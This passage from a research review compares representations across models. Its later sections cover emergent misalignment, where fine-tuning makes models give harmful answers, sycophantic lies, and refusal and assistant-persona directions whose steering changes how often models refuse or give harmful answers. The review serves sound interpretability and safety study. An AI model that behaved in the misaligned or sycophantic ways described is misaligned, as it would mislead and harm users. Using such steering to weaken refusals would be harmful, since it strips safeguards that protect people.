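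Xu concludes that the same search procedure works across models but the circuits differ, since no two of the 12 results have the same main group of heads with a similar effect. The indirect-object task supports this well, because a different kind of head mattered most in each model. The other results are less clear. Previous-token heads were the main group in five of the 12 cases, and their effects on binding were similar in OLMo and OLMoE. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered OLMo's accuracy on the next-item task by 58 points, so most of the 81-point drop from removing the identified heads may not be specific to the task. Pythia got only 49% of the binding prompts right, so it may not have a reliable circuit for that task.

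Removing one group of heads at a time can also miss backup routes. On the indirect-object task, removing Pythia's name-copying heads raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing its subject-suppressing heads lowered it by 33. Removing both lowered it by 53 and made the model rank the wrong name above the right one. Two models with the same two routes could therefore seem to use different circuits if they relied on each route to different degrees. Xu tested only one training run of each model, so the results cannot show how much of the variation comes from the random seed.

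### Shared circuits in vision models

Large vision models may have more in common. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries that cover several layers of two models at once, then found the features that each model's circuit used for each image class. A few hundred features shared by both circuits produced 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features in the joint dictionary were part of only one model's circuit, so the models sometimes use the same concepts to different degrees.

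Like joint sparse autoencoders, the method may miss features specific to one model. The accuracy figures are more informative because they show that the shared features account for most of what the circuits do. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training, which would be hard to explain if the dictionary alone produced the similarity.

### One model, many circuits

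A more basic problem for all these comparisons is that a single model can have many valid circuits for the same behaviour. Suppose a signal can reach the output by path P or path Q, and either is enough. A search that tests P first will remove it, because Q still works, and then has to keep Q. A search that tests Q first will keep P instead. The two circuits have no path in common, although they come from the same model.

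*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from an earlier sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" leads to "D". The researchers ran an automated search for circuits on common tokens, rare tokens and several groups in between. They ran the search three times per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

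The models seemed to process common and rare tokens similarly, even though the circuits for them contained different connections. A circuit found with one kind of token generally worked for the others too. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable between common and rare tokens. Even repeated searches on the same kind of token gave different circuits that worked equally well.

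As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The method correctly found different computations in the six models that used different components for the two rules. Its failure to find any in the copying task is therefore some evidence that there were none, although it could have missed very small differences or differences within a component.

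Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits hides the problem. The test keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the connections the search selected, which can make the circuit's accuracy appear up to 85 percentage points higher. As with sparse autoencoders, a difference between two models therefore means little unless it exceeds the difference between repeated searches on one model.

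### Comparing algorithms without identifying them

Researchers can't simply run one model's circuit in another to see if it works, because the two models' components don't correspond. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes avoiding this problem by treating two descriptions of an algorithm as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

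Since nobody can list every implementation, they approximate the test. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, ignoring linear transformations. If the two models use the same algorithm, each outcome should be about equally likely. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of trials in which each model is closer to its own variant, the score is

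1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

The score is 1 if both shares are 50%, 0.8 if both are 60%, and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that they had programmed to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of models that ran the same program had high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score can therefore show partial agreement, which is useful because whether two models use the same algorithm depends on the level of description.

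On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 on average across the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Earlier manual studies had likewise found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. But the method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so uncertainty about circuits affects it too. Models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their representations similar regardless of algorithm. The programmed transformers are evidence against this explanation, because variants with different architectures still matched when they ran the same program. However, the test on language models included no pair from different families already known to share an algorithm.

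## Stitching models together and transferring directions between them

Researchers can directly test whether one model can use another's representations by feeding it the other model's activations through a simple map. Similarity scores between the two models' representations cannot show this.

### What stitching tests

Stitching joins the early layers of one network, the front model, to the late layers of another, the end model. If f≤i stands for the front model's first i layers and g>j for the end model's layers after the jth, the stitched network computes

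g>j(T(f≤i(x))).

The map T is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Researchers fit T while keeping both networks' weights fixed. The usual score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the end model's accuracy, so a stitched network with 90% accuracy scores 0.96 if the end model has 94%.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, and separately Csiszárik and colleagues, stitched together image classifiers trained on the same task under different settings. The stitched networks lost little accuracy, which suggested that all successful networks learn functionally similar representations.

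A small loss of accuracy shows that the front model's layer contains the information the end model needs for the task, and that an affine map can convert it into a form the end model can use. The two layers may still differ in geometry, because an affine map can stretch and mix directions, and the two networks may have extracted the information from different parts of the input.

### Why a good stitch can mislead

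Researchers usually fit T by training the stitched network on the task itself. This training optimizes only for correct answers, so T can produce activations far from the end model's usual ones. Suppose the end model normally represents cats near (3, 1) and dogs near (1, 3), and its later layers output "cat" whenever the first number is larger. A stitch that sends cats to (50, 0) and dogs to (0, 50) is perfectly accurate, although the end model never produces such vectors itself.

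Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that this happens in practice. They trained ten copies each of a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, then checked which layer each method rated most similar to a given layer. The best match should be the layer itself within one network, and the layer at the same depth when comparing two copies.

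| Method | Correct within one network (convolutional / transformer) | Correct between copies (convolutional / transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 64% / 24% | 35% / 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% / 100% | 66% / 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% / 100% | 93% / 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 35% |

When similarity was measured by task-trained stitching, a layer often came out as more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, the researchers trained detectors to recognise activations that the end model would not normally produce. In most cases the detectors could distinguish the stitched activations from the end model's own, even though the stitched network was usually still accurate.

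Balogh and Jelasity instead recommend direct matching, which ignores the task and fits T to minimise the distance between T(f≤i(x)) and the end model's own activations for the same input. When such a stitch is accurate, the detectors also classify its activations as normal. In tests like those of Ding and colleagues, its accuracy had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with functional differences. Task-trained stitches are still useful for showing that two representations differ. If a stitch fails even though it doesn't have to match the end model's own activations, the front layer probably lacks something the end model needs.

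Almudévar and Ortega (2026), however, proved in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that a perfect stitch shows only that the front layer has all the task-relevant information in the end layer, not the reverse. For example, a network's own fifth layer is a perfect stitch from the fourth layer's output to the fifth's, but no map back can recover information that the fifth layer discards. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions and take the lower score. The result also depends on the task. If one model represents which digit an image shows and another represents only whether the digit is odd or even, stitching can work both ways for telling odd from even but not for naming the digit.

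Even direct matching in both directions can miss a difference between two models. Suppose every cat in a dataset has a red background and every dog a blue one. One model detects the background and the other the shape of the ears. The two always agree on these photographs, so an affine map can match them perfectly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues in which networks that relied on different visual cues could similarly be stitched together.

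Their fix is to test whether the two models ignore the same things. They start from random noise and adjust it until the front model represents it almost exactly as it represents a given photograph. In the example, the resulting image might have a red background but no ears. They fit the stitch on such images, using the end model's own responses to them as the target, and then test it on ordinary photographs. If the end model relies on ears, its responses to the generated images will lack the information about ears that it needs, and the stitch will fail.

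With this check, networks that used different cues appeared less similar than before. Networks trained to resist adversarial images also looked less like ordinary networks than earlier stitching had suggested. But the check may be too strict, because the images are artificial and the end model may respond oddly to them for reasons unrelated to the cues it normally uses.

### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

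Researchers can also use a map between two models to transfer a single direction, such as a probe or a steering vector. Suppose model B's activations are approximately an affine function of model A's, and the reverse is also true:

h_B ≈ Mh_A + b and h_A ≈ Nh_B + c.

A steering vector δ is a displacement. Adding it to h_A changes Mh_A + b by Mδ, so its counterpart in B is Mδ, and the offset b cancels. A probe w instead turns an activation vector into a score, w·h_A. To use it on B, one has to convert B's activations into A's:

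w·(Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant.

The probe's counterpart is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w.

For example, suppose B doubles A's first coordinate and halves its second. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, ½). The probe (1, 1), which adds A's two coordinates, becomes (½, 2), because it has to halve B's first coordinate and double its second to give the same score. The two vectors were identical in A but have a cosine similarity of 0.47 in B. If the map is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so both rules give the same vector.

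In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared how probing and steering directions transfer among Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used 12,800 neutral texts to fit maps both ways between every pair of models, then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment. For steering, they used the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. For probing, they corrected this difference for variation within each group, because they had found that the best direction for detecting a concept was usually not the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

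They measured a probe by the probability that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, where 0.5 is chance. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of its above-chance performance scores 0.89. Transferred steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and in 11 of 12 cases this percentage was lower than the one for the corresponding probe.

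The pattern is consistent but not conclusive. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, and the cases are not independent because they involve the same three models. Probes also had an advantage because the target models' own probes scored close to perfect, which compresses differences. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65–79% and beat steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted text about the two concepts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

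### From small models to large ones

Transfer should be easier between models of the same family, which have similar designs and training data. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that an affine map connects the representations of any two models that share training data and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They suggested that each model's space is a projection of one larger, universal space. To test this, they fitted a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens of text and used it to transfer steering vectors. The transferred vectors could make the larger model write about dogs or respond in French, and also affected whether it refused harmful requests.

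In a broader test on multiple-choice questions, the larger model's answers under transferred and native steering were highly correlated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of answers came from the same model on the same questions and would have been perfectly correlated if neither vector had any effect. Bello and colleagues mention that Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

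Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, examined three pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They fitted maps in both directions using a form of direct matching, with a penalty for any change in the activations after mapping them to the other model and back. When they ran text through the early layers of GPT-2 small and then the late layers of GPT-2 medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium model alone. The medium model's late layers could use the small model's activations but could not make up for what the small model's early layers had missed. Stitching Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, which was worse than either model alone.

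These maps can also transfer a finished sparse autoencoder. Its encoder works like a set of probes and its decoder like a set of steering vectors, so each follows the corresponding rule. Without further training, the transferred SAEs were poor:

| Models | Variance unexplained in the small model | Variance unexplained after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 11% | 39% |
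| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 21% | 42% |

One reason is that a linear map cannot create new dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so the transferred directions miss at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions. But the transferred SAEs were good starting points for training. For the Pythia models, training from them took 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, even including the computation for the map.

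Probes transferred better. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on the activations of Pythia 70M was about as accurate on Pythia 160M as a probe trained on Pythia 160M itself. Probes that used only a few SAE latents transferred poorly for identifying programming and human languages, unless Chen and colleagues refitted them on the larger model.

Steering worked for some concepts and failed for others. The researchers took vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language and transferred them to Gemma 2 9B. These are some of the results:

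| Language | Answers in that language, 9B's own vector | Answers in that language, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The French result shows that comparing a transferred vector with the target model's own vector can mislead if the target's own vector is bad. Transfer may have failed for Greek and Czech because the map was fitted on too few examples of them, rather than because the two models represent these languages differently. Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the map. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly, perhaps because this text contained none of the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

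In the GPT-2 pair, latents that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity for more specific meanings.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) showed that steering vectors can also be transferred between models from different families using a map fitted by least squares. Restricting the map to a rotation is a stricter test, because a rotation cannot stretch the space.

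### Plato's Key

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a rotation and a single change of scale are enough for one language model to use another's representation of a subject. Language models seem to recall facts in two stages. Early and middle layers build up a representation of the subject at its last token, and later layers use it as a key to look up the answer. The researchers gave the recipient model the text "The capital of Germany is", replaced its key, the activations at "Germany", with a converted version of the donor model's activations at "France", and checked whether the answer changed from "Berlin" to "Paris".

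The conversion is

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A),

where z_A is the donor's key, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys, R is the Procrustes map, and s is the ratio of the overall spread of the recipient's keys to that of the donor's. The researchers fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall and tested it on facts about other subjects.

They tested 20 pairs of donor and recipient, using 12 models from eight families with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The answer changed to the donor's in a median of 41% of swaps (range 34% to 46%). Random rotations and rotations fitted to shuffled facts did so in at most 2.2%. The best comparison is with the recipient's own key for "France", which changed the answer in only 55% of cases, so the rotated keys were about three-quarters as effective as native ones.

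More flexible maps seldom helped. Ridge regression, which fits any linear map but penalises large weights, was significantly better than the rotation for one pair and worse for 11. Much of this disadvantage seems to come from shrinking keys towards the average, because once the researchers corrected the scale, ridge regression was better for four pairs and worse for three. A small neural network was also better than the rotation for only one pair.

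Rotating a key from one model to a third through a second retained a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating it directly. This is good evidence that all three models share a common structure, because errors should accumulate across the two rotations if each pair shared a different one. The common structure also seems to occupy relatively few dimensions, since a rotation limited to 256 principal components per model kept a median of 74% of the full accuracy. Transferred keys also let recipient models answer 18% of questions about facts that they store but normally fail to recall.

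### The Jacobian lens

Plato's Key compares how models represent subjects. Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, also published in November 2026, compares how changes to models' activations affect their outputs. It uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July to study Claude models.

The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that describes how a small change in its activations changes the final layer's. The lens averages this matrix over many texts to get J. If u is the vector with which the model scores a word at its output, then

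v = Jᵀu

is the direction in the earlier layer that most increases the word's score, to a first approximation. Suppose J has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and u is (1, 0). Then v is (1, 2), so increasing the layer's first activation by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, and increasing the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.2.

Murphy and Brostow computed such vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. In late layers, the average chance-corrected CKA between families was 0.78. Some of this agreement comes from the output vectors u, which alone gave 0.64. The average was still 0.72 after the researchers removed what word co-occurrence statistics could predict. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

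The researchers then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors for 300 other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared each transferred vector's effects on 2,499 other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. In late layers, the average rank correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map. The rotation therefore reached 92% of the linear map's correlation, even though it cannot stretch the space. This percentage compares the two maps and does not mean that the transferred vector is 92% as strong as the receiver's own.

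That distinction matters most for image classifiers. The researchers took 19 vision transformers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes without any text. They used some of the class names to fit rotations between these classifiers and the language models, then tested the rotations on the rest. Steering worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of models. A language model's vector for a class raised the classifier's relative score for that class by an average of 3.1, which multiplies the odds by about 20. But the classifier's own vector raised the score by 13.5, so the transferred vector had only 23% of the native effect. In the other direction, the figure was 20%. The best linear map did little better, at 27% and 23%.

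About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to related classes. Compared only with its close relatives, the intended class gained most in 47% of tests, against 29% by chance. This fits the evidence that vision and language models agree more on broad categories than on details.

Vision models trained without labels, such as DINOv2, showed no such alignment. With a classifier added on top, they agreed with language models less than networks with random weights did, and larger versions agreed even less. The alignment therefore seems to depend on training the whole model to produce words or labelled categories, which people devised and also write about.

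It is not clear why a rotation works so well. Roeder and colleagues' theorem allows any invertible linear map, not just a rotation, between models with the same predictions. Most transformers rescale each activation vector to a standard length before using it. Murphy and Brostow prove that this fixes the angles between the lens vectors within each model, but it doesn't make the angles the same in different models. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models agree because they learn the same relations between concepts, and leave testing this to future work.

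### Has the Platonic hypothesis been validated?

Two days after its release, the AI researcher Andrew Trask argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026) that Plato's Key had confirmed the hypothesis. Trask writes that networks are converging on the same neurons and that companies are spending billions on "copies of the ~same AI". Trask infers that 99.99% of training rediscovers what earlier models contain, and that AI capabilities will probably plateau once the world runs out of new concepts.

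The experiment shows that one model can use another's representation, which similarity scores alone cannot establish, and that the map between them can be very simple. But it doesn't show that models have the same neurons. A rotation mixes neurons, and would be unnecessary if they already matched. Only 1–5% of neurons in GPT-2 models had close counterparts in other training runs.

The experiment also cannot show how much knowledge two models share, because Cheng and colleagues tested each pair only on facts that both models could recall. The 99.99% figure does not come from their results. The task was also narrow. They replaced one vector in a short prompt about facts such as capitals and authors. Models that represent countries similarly could still differ in how they reason, plan or decide what to refuse.

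The hypothesis also predicts that larger models converge more, but Plato's Key offers little sign of this. Keys from Gemma 2 9B worked in Llama 3.1 8B 41% of the time, while keys from the larger Gemma 2 27B worked 35% of the time. All 12 models process text, so the results don't show whether vision and language models converge. Murphy and Brostow found only partial transfer between those two kinds of model.

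Other recent studies of language models are more cautious. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) accepts the finding by Gröger and colleagues that measures of global geometry give the hypothesis limited support, and relies on local measures instead. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CKA between middle layers depends more on a model's type of architecture than on its developer or training data, although the mutual kNN results were inconclusive. Architecture should matter less than this if all models were converging on one representation regardless of design.

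The hypothesis, even if true, would not imply the plateau that Trask predicts. Models that learn from similar text may well represent the same countries and authors in the same way, but we could not infer from this how many concepts remain for later models to learn.

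## Safety-relevant directions across language models

Researchers have found directions in language models for truth, refusal, harmful behaviour and the assistant persona. When they describe such a direction as universal, they may be making any of three claims:

1. The same method finds a direction for the concept in every model.
2. The directions in different models correspond, so a map fitted on other material takes one to the other.
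3. A direction from one model works in another, as a probe or a steering vector.

The first claim is the weakest. The usual method subtracts a model's average activation on one set of texts from its average on another, which gives a direction whenever the two averages differ. That direction is informative only if it also separates new texts or changes the model's behaviour. Testing the third claim requires a comparison with random vectors, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can change what a model writes.

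### Truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" often fail on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Australia". They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, t_G, marks truth in general, while the other, t_P, reverses when a statement is negated. Affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. A probe trained on affirmative statements points roughly along t_G + t_P, so it separates negated statements in proportion to

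(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards.

*Truth is Universal* reports the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, including a version of LLaMA3-8B without chat training. This supports the first claim, but the study did not map directions between models.

The subspace also changes between layers of the same model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. As the formula predicts, probes from the surrounding layers misclassified almost all negated statements. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude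 that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage of processing. Truth directions also appeared in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, and probes generalised worse when a statement took several steps to check.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth directions for different tasks were largely perpendicular, although probes transferred among tests of factual recall. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that such results do not rule out a general truth direction. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, usually worked on the others. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, including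 sycophantic lies.

Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity poorly predicts whether one probe can replace another. It explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 98% for a version that weights each direction by its variance in the data. Suppose two probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, but the weighted one is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because both probes' outputs depend mostly on the first coordinate.

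For truth directions, the best evidence for the second and third claims is Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, in which probes mapped between three model families kept most of their accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every model has a consistent truth direction, but finds more consistency under negation in more capable models, which hints at convergence.

### Refusal

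In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They located it separately in each model, so this too is evidence for the first claim.

A single direction may also be too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed geometrically. The directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for refusals due to a missing capability or an unclear request. Yet steering with any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because all the kinds share a core set of latents, while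 other latents affect the style of the refusal.

Refusal directions transfer unevenly between languages within one model. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that these directions were nearly parallel across languages where safety training worked well. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended this work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Directions from English and Belarusian affected refusal in most of the languages tested. The model seldom refused harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, and directions from those languages had no reliable effect even in their own language. This is unsurprising because the method needs the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, and those representations overlapped heavily in both languages. Strengthening refusal with the English direction almost eliminated harmful answers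 in Belarusian but only about halved them in Bashkir and Tajik.

In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) made models safer by building a safety direction into their weights. They tested whether these directions transfer between models by swapping those of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have the same number of dimensions. On one set of adversarial prompts, the smaller model's rate of harmful answers fell from 81% to 44% with its own direction and to 35% with the larger model's. The larger model's rate fell from 83% to 73% with its own direction and to 77% with the smaller model's.

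This result is hard to interpret because the researchers used no map. McCann found that the best rotation between separately trained Pythia models looked random. Two unrelated directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions, the size of these models, typically have a cosine of about 0.01. Either the two Qwen models share coordinates because of something in their training, or part of the benefit does not depend on the exact direction. The comparison did not include a random vector, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

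### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) credit its discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code.

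Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one model on different harmful datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each. The cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, found that the changes to the weights were similar too. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) suggests that this happens because the general solution fits the data more efficiently and is more stable, although a model can also learn to misbehave in just the narrow domain of its fine-tuning data.

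These copies started from the same weights, so their agreement says little about separately trained models. It also depends on the data. Li, Dai and colleagues extended the comparison to code, and rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content:

| Datasets compared | Base model | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |
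| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.12 |

In the medical copy of Olmo, suppressing the copy's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but suppressing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Changing the format also roughly halved how often fine-tuning caused misalignment. Directions from weakly misaligned copies may be noisier, which could explain some of the low cosine similarities.

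In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such copies also use the same components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model towards the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, whereas random lists would rarely share even one. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

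| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies, as measured by which of two prepared answers each copy preferred, so the copies seem to share part of a mechanism. But the final tests used only nine prompts, and all three datasets contained advice, the format in which directions were already known to agree. Copies trained on insecure code would be a harder test.

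Other superficial details, such as answer length, also matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky examples did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers equalised the lengths, safe examples removed the misalignment more slowly, and risky examples brought it back. A direction that recurs across datasets could similarly reflect a shared style, particularly since language models wrote all three advice datasets in much the same way.

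In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) tested all three claims across model families. Syed fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code and counted how many of 115 non-coding prompts produced answers containing code or insecure programming patterns. This count measures how often the training affected answers to non-coding prompts, not how harmful those answers were.

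The first claim held. Subtracting each model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51, while subtracting random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models. Fine-tuning on secure code produced no detectable direction in Qwen, which is surprising because almost any fine-tuning shifts activations a little.

The evidence for the other two claims was weaker. Linear maps transferred some directions between models well and others badly. Mapped directions reduced the count by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 pairings, but random or perpendicular vectors of the same length did about as well, so the effect was real but not specific to misalignment. Syed worked with only 115 prompts, far fewer than the models have dimensions, so better maps might change this result.

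### The Assistant Axis

Chat models normally respond as a helpful assistant but can play other characters. In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates the two in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it 240 questions under five different instructions per role. They kept the answers that fitted the role and averaged the activations over them. The Assistant Axis is

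average activation as the default assistant − average over the role vectors.

Steering along it made models more or less willing to take on another identity.

To compare the models without a map between them, the researchers found the main directions of variation among each model's role vectors and checked whether the models arranged the roles similarly along them. The first direction resembled the Assistant Axis, and its role scores correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. For the second direction, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 with Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's direction was almost unrelated to theirs. The correlations for the first direction are good evidence that the models correspond, but only for the broadest distinction among personas. The study did not test whether one model's axis can steer another.

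The axis also varies with language within a single model. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted it from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Sampling noise explains little of this variation, because two extractions in the same language had a cosine of 0.97 for English and 0.89 for Swahili. Correcting for this noise would raise Swahili's cosine with English only from 0.38 to about 0.41.

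Languages with more web pages generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, at 0.62, possibly because the developer trained the Chinese persona differently. The axes differed much less in their effects on behaviour than in their geometry. Steering towards the assistant cut the rate of harmful answers to adversarial prompts from 51% to 23%. Using a language's own axis instead of the English one gave only one significant improvement, of 1.8 percentage points.

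### Shared training or deeper convergence

Developers train chat models for similar purposes, often with similar methods and examples. If two models learn to refuse the same kinds of request, each must distinguish those requests from others somewhere in its activations, and a method that looks for the difference will find it. Models trained to play the same polite, methodical assistant will also all separate that character from a pirate or a ghost. Researchers make the directions more similar still by extracting them with the same prompts. These similarities can arise even if the models did not converge on a common representation during pretraining. Models with the same safety training can still differ, since Chang and colleagues found that pretraining runs affect which prompts a model fails to refuse.

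Some of the structure seems to exist before post-training. The truth subspace exists in a base model, which has had only pretraining, and Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models without safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers after it, and this worked even with activations from the base version. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same persona directions in the base version of Gemma as in the chat version. However, they had the base version process answers written by the chat version, so the similarity may come partly from the text.

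Post-training also changes representations that the base model already had. In Ying and colleagues' tests on Llama 70B, probes for other kinds of truth ranked an honest answer above a sycophantic lie 74% of the time in the base model but only 62% in the chat model (guessing would give 50%).

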